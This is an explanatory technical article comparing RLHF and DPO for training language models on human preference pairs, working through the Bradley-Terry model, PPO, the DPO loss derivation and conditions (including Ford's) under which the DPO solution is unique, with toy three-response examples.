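# RLHF and DPO compared: training behaviour, performance, and whether the DPO solution is unique

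## What do RLHF and DPO train a language model to do?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) both train a language model to produce responses that people prefer. Both use data in which a person reads two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. In RLHF, developers first use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give responses numerical scores. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses with high scores. In DPO, developers leave out the reward model and reinforcement learning, and fit the language model directly to the choices with a single classification loss, much as one would train a spam filter. The two methods have the same optimal solution under certain conditions, but ordinary preference data often fail to meet those conditions, which is the starting point for much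 of the debate over the two methods.

Authors disagree about whether the term RLHF includes DPO. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents DPO as another way to solve the RLHF objective. A survey for statisticians with the same title, by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), covers both "two-stage RLHF" and one-stage DPO. To keep the two methods distinct, RLHF here means only the two-stage method, which trains a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning.

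### The starting point: supervised fine-tuning

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. The literature on RLHF and DPO calls the language model a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action.

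Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which teaches it language and facts but does not make it a good assistant. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses, called demonstrations, to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to make those responses more probable by minimising the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over them. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out that this amounts to imitation, because the minimiser is the policy closest to that of the people who wrote the demonstrations. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's fine-tuned version of GPT-3, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

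RLHF and DPO usually both start from the fine-tuned model. Both use a frozen copy of it as the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to measure how far training has moved the policy.

The later formulas are easier to follow with an example in which a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.4 each and C a probability of 0.2. A real model can produce vastly more responses, but most of the questions on which RLHF and DPO differ already arise with three.

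### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Writing an ideal response is slow, and there may be no single ideal for qualities such as tone or politeness. Comparing two responses is easier than writing an ideal one or grading one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent scores on an absolute scale, while synthetic tests suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. The resulting data consist of preference pairs, each written as a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response that won and $y_l$ is the response that lost.

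To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of this work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

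The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. As in Elo, predictions depend only on the difference between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

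The Bradley-Terry assumption is convenient but not quite right. It makes the choice practically certain when the gap in reward is large enough, whereas real people sometimes click the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore added a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

The standard way to estimate the rewards is *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose that people compared A with B four times and chose A three times. If $p$ is the probability of choosing A, the probability of that record is proportional to $p^3(1-p)$, which is greatest at $p = 3/4$. Under Bradley-Terry, a probability of 3/4 corresponds to a reward gap of $\log 3$, about 1.1 (logarithms are natural throughout), so this is the maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) of the gap. In practice, one minimises the negative logarithm of the likelihood,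 called a loss, which has the same solution.

### RLHF, first stage: the reward model

The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number for a prompt and response together. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry likelihood in negative-logarithm form:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\Big],$$

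where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the preference pairs. The loss falls as the winner's score rises above the loser's.

Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on 33,000 prompts. To save labellers' time, they asked for a ranking of four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping each prompt's pairs together in one batch prevented this. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for a policy with 175 billion, partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

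To test how well reward models predict people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of labellers in the held-out group 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice would have. This test covers only responses like those in the data.

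### RLHF, second stage: reward minus a penalty

In the second stage the reward model stays fixed and the policy changes. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second term penalizes differences from the reference policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

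Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It preserves some randomness in the policy and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. In their experiments on writing style, the labellers judged style, so the task also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

In the toy case, let $\beta = 1$ and suppose a reward model gives A a score of 1 and B and C scores of 0.

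| Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 (reference) | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.105 | 0.495 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.084 |

The policy that always answers A gets the most reward but has the lowest total, below even that of the untrained policy. A moderate shift towards A gives the highest total. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty on the last row shrinks to 0.09, and always answering A has a much higher total than the other two. The value of $\beta$ therefore determines how closely the trained policy follows the reward model.

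### What PPO does

With only three responses, one can work out the best policy on paper. A real language model has too many possible responses to sum over, and it generates text by sampling discrete tokens, so one cannot simply differentiate the average reward through the sampling step. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues devised for simulated robots and video games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). When applied to a language model, PPO runs in a loop.

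The current policy first writes responses to a batch of prompts. No human takes part in this step, and Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 unlabelled prompts for it. The reward model then scores each finished response, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty token by token, so it maximises $r(x, y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$.

Training then compares the reward with what was expected. A reward of 1 is better than expected if the policy normally gets 0.4 and worse if it normally gets 2. Another network, the value function, predicts the reward still to come from each point in a response. The *advantage* is roughly the reward obtained minus that prediction. In the toy case, if each response is treated as a single action, the policy's average reward at the start of training is 0.4, so A has an advantage of $+0.6$ and B and C have advantages of $-0.4$. Training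 should make A more probable and B and C less probable.

The last step changes the policy, and here PPO limits how much one batch can do. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of an action divided by its probability under the policy that drew the batch, and let $\hat{A}$ be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\Big(\rho\,\hat{A},\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\Big),$$

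where clipping means replacing any ratio outside the interval by its nearest end. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a typical setting, raising the probability of A from 0.4 improves the objective only until it reaches 0.48. Lowering B stops paying at 0.32. The minimum makes the limit one-sided: if an update has pushed a probability in the wrong direction, the objective still registers the full loss and the gradient can correct it. After a few passes over the batch, the policy writes new responses and the loop begins again.

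Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how much the policy changes. Clipping limits how far each update moves the policy from its own recent version, while the KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the frozen reference policy over the whole of training.

Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy earned 0 and the best result 1. Clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. The same objective with neither clipping nor penalty averaged $-0.39$, worse than random. It is less clear whether updates to language models need to be limited this much. Zeng and colleagues report the argument that gradients vary less in language-model fine-tuning than in the settings PPO was designed for. They also describe simpler algorithms, such as REINFORCE, that do not use a value function but still count as RLHF when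 they train a model against a reward model.

### From simulated robots to chatbots

The two-stage recipe began with simulated robots and Atari games rather than language models. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. They fitted a reward function to the answers while the agent learned to maximise it. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip without a hand-written reward function.

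Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and added the KL penalty to the reward. They trained it to continue text in a given style, and after 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used the same steps to train models to summarize Reddit posts.

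With InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues then extended RLHF to the broad mix of requests that customers send to a general-purpose model. They reported that labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That comparison reflects both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, but in the same evaluations the PPO models also beat models that had only supervised fine-tuning.

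When Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues published *Direct Preference Optimization* in May 2023, many teams were still struggling to build an open version of the RLHF pipeline, as Lambert recounts in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course. Most open models described as "aligned" had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. According to Lambert, it took until about autumn for people to find suitable data and settings for DPO, including surprisingly low learning rates, and models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made it popular.

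### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues started from the second-stage objective of RLHF. Its best policy has a known formula in terms of the reward, and one can turn the formula round to express the reward in terms of the policy. Putting that expression into the reward-model loss gives a loss for the policy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat{r}_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

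$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained, and only its parameters $\theta$ change. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference policy, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is the same coefficient that weights the KL penalty in RLHF.

The quantity $\hat{r}_\theta$ is the *implicit reward*. It is positive for a response that training has made more probable than it was under the reference policy, and negative for one made less probable. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with $\hat{r}_\theta$ in place of $r$. It is low when the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference is larger for the winner than for the loser.

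Return to the toy case with $\beta = 1$, and let the data hold one comparison, in which A beat B. Before training, the policy equals the reference, both implicit rewards are zero, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$. Now move the policy to 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.2 for C. The implicit reward of A is $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$ and that of B is $\log(0.2/0.4) \approx -0.693$. The margin between them is $\log 3 \approx 1.099$, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.75 that a person prefers A. The loss is therefore

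$$-\log 0.75 \approx 0.288.$$

For each pair, a gradient step on the loss pushes the log-probability of the winner up and that of the loser down, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w)\big)$. The weight is large when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order. In the toy case it is 0.5 at the start and 0.25 after the move towards A. If the policy had instead moved to 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, the weight would be 0.75. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

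In DPO, $\beta$ controls how far the policy moves from the reference policy, but less obviously than in RLHF, because the formula has no separate penalty for moving away. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same policy has a margin of only 0.11 and a loss of 0.640, barely below the starting value. To predict the choice of A with a probability of 0.75 again, the policy would have to raise the odds of A against B by a factor of $3^{10}$, about 59,000, instead of 3. A small $\beta$ thus lets the policy move further to fit the same data, as it does in RLHF.

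DPO training looks like ordinary supervised learning. For each pair of existing responses, DPO computes the probability of both under the model being trained and under a fixed reference policy, then adjusts only the model being trained. Ideally, the reference policy is the model that wrote the responses in the data. If that model is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a substitute on the preferred responses.

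The policy doesn't generate any responses during DPO training. In the toy case, PPO would sample C about one time in five at the start of training, and the reward model would score it. The DPO loss for the single comparison includes the probabilities of A and B, the two responses that somebody compared, but not the probability of C.

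## When do RLHF and DPO have the same solution?

RLHF and DPO have the same solution when the implicit reward of DPO's policy equals the true reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. The derivation starts from the known formula for the best policy in the second stage of RLHF.

### The best policy for a fixed reward

Take a single prompt $x$ and a fixed reward $r$. The second stage of RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

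$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Since $r = \beta \log \exp(r/\beta)$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}.$$

The denominator is nearly a policy itself. It gives every response a weight of at least zero, but the weights need not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, the normaliser $Z(x)$, produces a proper policy:

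$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

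In the earlier example with $\beta = 1$, the reward model gave A a score of 1 and the other responses 0. The weights are $0.4e \approx 1.087$ for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C, which add up to 1.687. Dividing each weight by this sum gives the best policy, $\pi^*$, with probabilities of 0.644, 0.237 and 0.119. Its objective is $\log 1.687 \approx 0.523$. The best of the policies in the earlier table, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, reached 0.495. The difference of 0.028 is that policy's KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

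We can also show that the optimum is unique without using the formula. Average reward is linear in the probabilities and the KL penalty is strictly convex, so the objective is strictly concave. An equal mixture of two different policies therefore always has a higher objective than the average of their two objectives. If two policies tied for best, their mixture would beat both, which is impossible. In the same example, the reference policy has an objective of 0.400 and the policy that always answers A has 0.084, an average of 0.242, while their equal mixture (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has 0.516. Without the penalty ($\beta = 0$), the optimum may not be unique, because if two responses tied for the highest reward, any mixture of the two would be optimal.

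The argument applies to probabilities, not to the weights of a neural network. Many settings of the weights give the same probabilities. For instance, swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves every output unchanged. A more serious problem is that a network of a given size can produce only some policies, and a mixture of two of these may not be among them. Suppose that A and B both have a reward of 1 and C has 0, and that a very restricted model can produce only (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The two policies tie with an objective of 0.695. An equal mixture of them would have 0.8, but the model cannot produce it. Even when a network can produce the best policy, the objective is generally not concave in the weights, so training can stop at a setting that is only locally best.

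### From the policy back to the reward

The formula for $\pi^*$ is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. According to Zeng and colleagues, Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly $10^{51}$ different ten-token responses. The sum cancels out in DPO.

To see why, take logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

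The first term is the implicit reward of $\pi^*$. The second is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

Under Bradley-Terry, the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is the logistic function of the left-hand side, and therefore of the right-hand side, which contains only the two policies. Replacing $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and taking the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons gives the DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues show that the same cancellation works for full rankings under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer lists.

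Rafailov and colleagues prove that this substitution loses nothing important, even though implicit rewards must correspond to probabilities that add up to 1, while a reward function can assign any numbers to the responses. Two rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Within each such family of rewards, exactly one member is the implicit reward of some policy, and subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any other member gives it. The proof requires $\beta$ to be positive and the reference policy to give every response some probability. If there are no limits on what either model can represent, DPO can therefore fit any pattern of choices that a separate reward model can.

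The constant does not change the best policy, but it can affect how easily reinforcement learning finds it. Rafailov and colleagues argue that without a suitable baseline to subtract from the reward, the gradient estimates in methods such as PPO can be very noisy. PPO's value function provides a baseline but can be difficult to train, whereas DPO does not need a baseline.

### A worked example

Suppose people compare A with B thousands of times and choose A in three out of four comparisons. They also compare B with C thousands of times and choose B in three out of four. As before, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and $\beta = 1$.

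RLHF first fits the rewards. A preference of 3 to 1 corresponds to a reward gap of $\log 3$, so A is $\log 3$ above B and B is $\log 3$ above C. Setting the reward of C to 0 gives B a reward of 1.099 and A one of 2.197. The second stage multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the reward and divides by the sum of these products, which is 5.

| Response | Reference probability | Fitted reward | exp(reward) | Product | Best policy |
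|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 2.197 | 9 | 3.6 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.099 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

DPO reaches the same policy without computing these rewards. Its loss on the comparisons between A and B is lowest when the margin between their implicit rewards is $\log 3$. The reference policy gives A and B equal probabilities, so this means

$$\log \frac{\pi(A)/0.4}{\pi(B)/0.4} = \log 3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi(A) = 3\,\pi(B).$$

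The comparisons between B and C call for the same margin, but here the reference policy already makes B twice as probable as C:

$$\log \frac{\pi(B)/0.4}{\pi(C)/0.2} = \log 3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi(B) = 6\,\pi(C).$$

A is thus 18 times as probable as C. The three probabilities add up to $25\,\pi(C)$, so C has a probability of 0.04, B has 0.24 and A has 0.72.

RLHF and DPO agree for any $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, both produce a policy that makes A $3^{10}$ times as probable as B, so it almost always answers A.

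### How closely the implicit reward must match

In the worked example, the implicit rewards are $\log(0.72/0.4) \approx 0.588$ for A, $-0.511$ for B and $-1.609$ for C. Each is 1.609 below the corresponding reward in the table, and 1.609 is $\log 5$, the logarithm of the normaliser. In general, the policy is optimal if and only if

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) + C(x) \quad \text{for every response } y,$$

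where $C(x)$ may vary with the prompt but not with the response.

*Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a 1:1 linear relationship between the two rewards, or *slope-1 linearity*. In a plot of the implicit reward against the true reward for all responses to a prompt, the points must lie on a line with a slope of 1. The paper proves that a policy satisfies this condition if and only if it is optimal, and credits the proof largely to earlier work. The optimal policy satisfies the condition because of the formula for the reward given above. Conversely, if a policy satisfies it, its probabilities can differ from those of $\pi^*$ only by a common factor, which must be 1 because both sets of probabilities add up to 1.

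The condition is much stricter than ranking the responses correctly. If the implicit rewards in the example ranked A above B and B above C, but with gaps twice as large as they should be, the policy would give A, B and C probabilities of about 0.895, 0.099 and 0.006. That is the best policy for $\beta = 0.5$, so it would be further from the reference policy than the chosen penalty warrants. The condition also covers every possible response, including those nobody has compared.

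Hong and colleagues tested whether a DPO-trained model meets the condition by pairing prompts with responses taken from other prompts. People would almost never prefer a mismatched response, so its implicit reward should be far below that of an ordinary losing response, but it was not substantially lower. The test is indirect because the true rewards were unknown, though an answer to the wrong question is a fairly safe example of a bad response. Hong and colleagues attribute the failure to the DPO loss lacking a unique solution, but limited model capacity or imperfect training could produce the same pattern.

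### What the equivalence depends on

The derivation assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the models can represent the solution, that the comparisons determine every difference in reward, and that training finds the exact optimum. None of these conditions is guaranteed in practice.

Bradley-Terry gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent circular preferences. Suppose that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each in three out of four comparisons. The maximum-likelihood fit gives all three responses the same reward, so both RLHF and DPO leave the reference policy unchanged. The two methods still agree because they fit the same wrong model to the same data, but we can no longer claim that their shared solution is best for the people who made the choices. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets out to remove this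 limitation. Some variants of DPO use a different model of choice (see "Which changes to DPO restore a unique solution, and do they help?").

With unlimited data and exact optimisation, RLHF and DPO both reach the highest possible value of the penalised objective if the policy class contains the optimal policy and, for RLHF, the reward class contains the true reward. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, but doubt that both conditions hold in practice. They point to InstructGPT, whose reward model was far smaller than its largest policy.

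Shi and colleagues also argue that the optimal policy is harder to represent than the reward. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy must assign a probability to the first token before the rest exists, and the right probability depends on the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference policy's possible continuations of that token. A network may therefore be large enough to learn the reward but too small to learn the optimal policy. In that case, the RLHF solution is the policy with the highest penalised reward among those the network can represent, while the DPO solution is the one that best predicts the comparisons, and these can differ ("When does a separate reward model help or hurt?").

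The comparisons must also link the responses to one another. In the worked example nobody compared A with C, but adding the reward gaps between A and B and between B and C gives $2 \log 3$, which implies that people would choose A over C nine times out of ten. Without the comparisons between B and C, nothing in the data would determine the reward of C. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, observe that only a limited number of prompt-response pairs in real datasets are ever compared with others, and ask why a model designed for matches between many players should suit such data. For responses outside the comparisons, the result depends on how the network generalises. When the data leave some rewards undetermined, the DPO loss can have many solutions, only one of which is the RLHF optimum ("Does the DPO loss have a unique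 maximum-likelihood solution?"). The choice of which responses to compare also matters ("Does it matter which model wrote the responses being compared?").

Neither method can optimise its objective exactly. RLHF can only estimate its objective from sampled responses. Rafailov and colleagues tested it by training GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Even with direct access to the classifier's scores, PPO got less reward than DPO at the same KL divergence. No policy can get more reward at a given divergence than the exact solution of the penalised objective, so PPO must have failed to reach that solution. DPO also trains a neural network by gradient steps, and its training follows a different path from RLHF's even when the two have the same optimum ("How do probabilities move during DPO and RLHF training?").

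## Does the DPO loss have a unique maximum-likelihood solution?

The DPO loss usually has no unique maximum-likelihood solution on ordinary preference data. It has a single best policy only if chains of comparisons connect every possible response to every other, and no group of responses beats the rest every time. A typical dataset has a few responses per prompt and one label per pair, so it meets neither condition. If a response was never compared with the others, many different policies share the same minimal loss. If one response won every comparison, no finite rewards minimise the loss, which keeps falling as the probabilities of the losing responses shrink towards zero. The reward model in RLHF has both problems too, because developers fit it with the same likelihood, so the lack of a unique solution is not in itself a reason to prefer RLHF.

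### Non-uniqueness that does no harm

Some kinds of non-uniqueness don't change the policy. For example, the same constant can be added to every reward for a prompt, or different network weights can produce the same probabilities. Non-uniqueness is a problem only when two policies with the same loss assign different probabilities to the same response.

### Ford's condition

L. R. Ford published the answer to this question for tournaments in 1957, long before anyone applied it to language models. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, restate it in terms of teams and games. Finite estimates exist if and only if, for every way of dividing the teams into two groups, each group has won at least one game against the other.

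For preference data, the teams are the responses to one prompt and the games are the comparisons. In a *comparison graph*, an arrow runs from each winner to the response it beat. Ford's condition holds when one can follow the arrows from any response to any other. The worked example that compares A with B and B with C meets this condition. People chose A over B three times out of four, which gives an arrow from A to B, and the remaining votes give an arrow back. The same goes for B and C. Without the minority votes, no path would lead from C to A, and the condition would fail.

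The condition is necessary because, at a finite maximum-likelihood estimate, the expected number of wins for each response equals the number it actually had. The same is true of any group of responses, with each comparison inside the group adding exactly one win to both totals. If one group won every comparison with the rest, the expected total would be below the actual total, because Bradley-Terry with finite rewards gives each of those wins a probability below 1. No finite estimate would then exist. If the two groups were never compared, the totals can match, but adding the same amount to every reward in one group doesn't change the fit, so there are infinitely many estimates.

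The condition is also sufficient. Suppose the rewards keep moving in a fixed direction, other than one that adds the same constant to all of them. By Ford's condition, at least one of the responses whose rewards rise fastest lost to a response outside that group. The model's probability for that result approaches zero, so the log-likelihood falls without limit. Since the log-likelihood is concave and falls this way in every such direction, it has a maximum at finite rewards.

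The maximum is unique for a similar reason. Suppose two sets of rewards both maximized the likelihood. If their margins differed on any compared pair, the average of the two sets would fit better than either, because $\log \sigma$ is strictly concave. The two sets must therefore have the same margin on every compared pair. Since the comparisons link all the responses, the sets can differ only by a constant, so they correspond to the same policy.

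When Ford's condition fails, some fitted probabilities may still be well determined. Butler and Whelan show that whether this is true for any two responses depends on which paths exist in the comparison graph.

| Paths between $y_1$ and $y_2$ | Fitted probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ |
|---|---|
| In both directions | A definite value between 0 and 1 |
| Only from $y_1$ to $y_2$ | 1 |
| None | Any value from 0 to 1 |

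The last two rows correspond to the two harmful failures of the DPO loss.

### A response that nobody compared

Suppose that people compared A with B and chose A three times out of four, but never compared C with anything. As before, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and $\beta = 1$. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. It is lowest when A is three times as probable as B, where it equals

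$$-\tfrac{3}{4}\log\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4}\log\tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.562.$$

C can have any probability $c$ below 1, as long as A and B share the remainder in a ratio of 3 to 1. Every policy of the form

$$\big(0.75(1-c),\; 0.25(1-c),\; c\big)$$

is a minimiser.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7425, 0.2475, 0.01 | 0.562 | 0.311 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.562 | 0.105 |
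| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.562 | 0.434 |
| 0.0075, 0.0025, 0.99 | 0.562 | 1.541 |

The policy in the second row seems reasonable given the data. The policy in the last row has exactly the same loss, yet it almost always gives an answer that no labeller has seen. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is also about fifteen times as large. The KL term in the second stage of RLHF would penalise that divergence. The DPO loss has no such term, since the reference policy enters only through the ratios for A and B.

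Even a million comparisons of A and B would only give a very precise estimate of how strongly people prefer A to B. They would not constrain C any further.

### A response that always wins

Now suppose that A won every comparison with B. Since the reference policy gives A and B the same probability, the loss for each comparison is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

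The loss is positive as long as B has any probability, and it approaches zero as B becomes vanishingly rare compared with A. With $\beta = 1$, the policy (0.79, 0.01, 0.2) has a loss of 0.0126. The policy (0.01, 0.0001, 0.9899) has a lower loss, 0.0100, even though it gives the preferred answer only 1% of the time. Its loss is lower because it makes A 100 times as probable as B, compared with 79 times for the first policy.

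A language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability, so the model can approach a loss of zero but never reach it. Training has no natural end point, so the result depends on when developers stop. Butler and Whelan describe the same problem in fitting models to tournament results, where an iterative procedure usually reaches its iteration limit because some estimates do not exist.

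Changing $\beta$ does not solve the problem. With $\beta = 0.1$, A would have to be $79^{10}$ times as probable as B, a factor of about $10^{19}$, to reduce the loss to 0.0126. Minimising the loss still pushes the policy towards never giving B. In RLHF with a fixed, finite reward, by contrast, each value of $\beta$ has its own best policy.

If people had also compared C with the other responses, one-sided results could cause a different problem. Suppose that A always beat B and B always beat C. The loss then approaches zero only as A becomes overwhelmingly more probable than B, and B overwhelmingly more probable than C. In this case the policy does approach a definite limit, always answering A. That limit is the same for every positive $\beta$, so $\beta$ in effect no longer provides the control it was supposed to.

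A single strict ranking always has this form, because every arrow points from a higher-ranked response to a lower-ranked one and no path leads back. The rankings by InstructGPT's labellers gave many pairs per prompt, but pairs from one strict ranking never contradict each other. More pairs per prompt therefore do not satisfy Ford's condition unless some of them conflict.

### When responses share parameters

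So far, each response has had its own reward, independent of the others. A neural network uses the same weights for every response, so training on A and B also changes its estimate of C's reward. The corresponding conditions come from logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features.

Describe each response by a list of features $\phi(x, y)$ and suppose that its reward is the weighted sum $\theta \cdot \phi(x, y)$. Each comparison contributes the difference between the winner's features and the loser's, $d = \phi(x, y_w) - \phi(x, y_l)$, and the model predicts the observed choice with probability $\sigma(\theta \cdot d)$. Butler and Whelan take three cases from earlier work on logistic regression:

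- In *complete separation*, some choice of weights makes $\theta \cdot d$ positive for every comparison. Multiplying those weights by a larger and larger number drives the loss to zero, so no finite minimiser exists.
- In *quasi-complete separation*, some choice of weights makes $\theta \cdot d$ positive for some comparisons and zero for the others, but no choice makes it positive for all. The loss approaches a limit above zero without reaching it.
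- In *overlap*, any weights that put no comparison in the wrong order make $\theta \cdot d$ zero for all of them. A finite minimiser exists.

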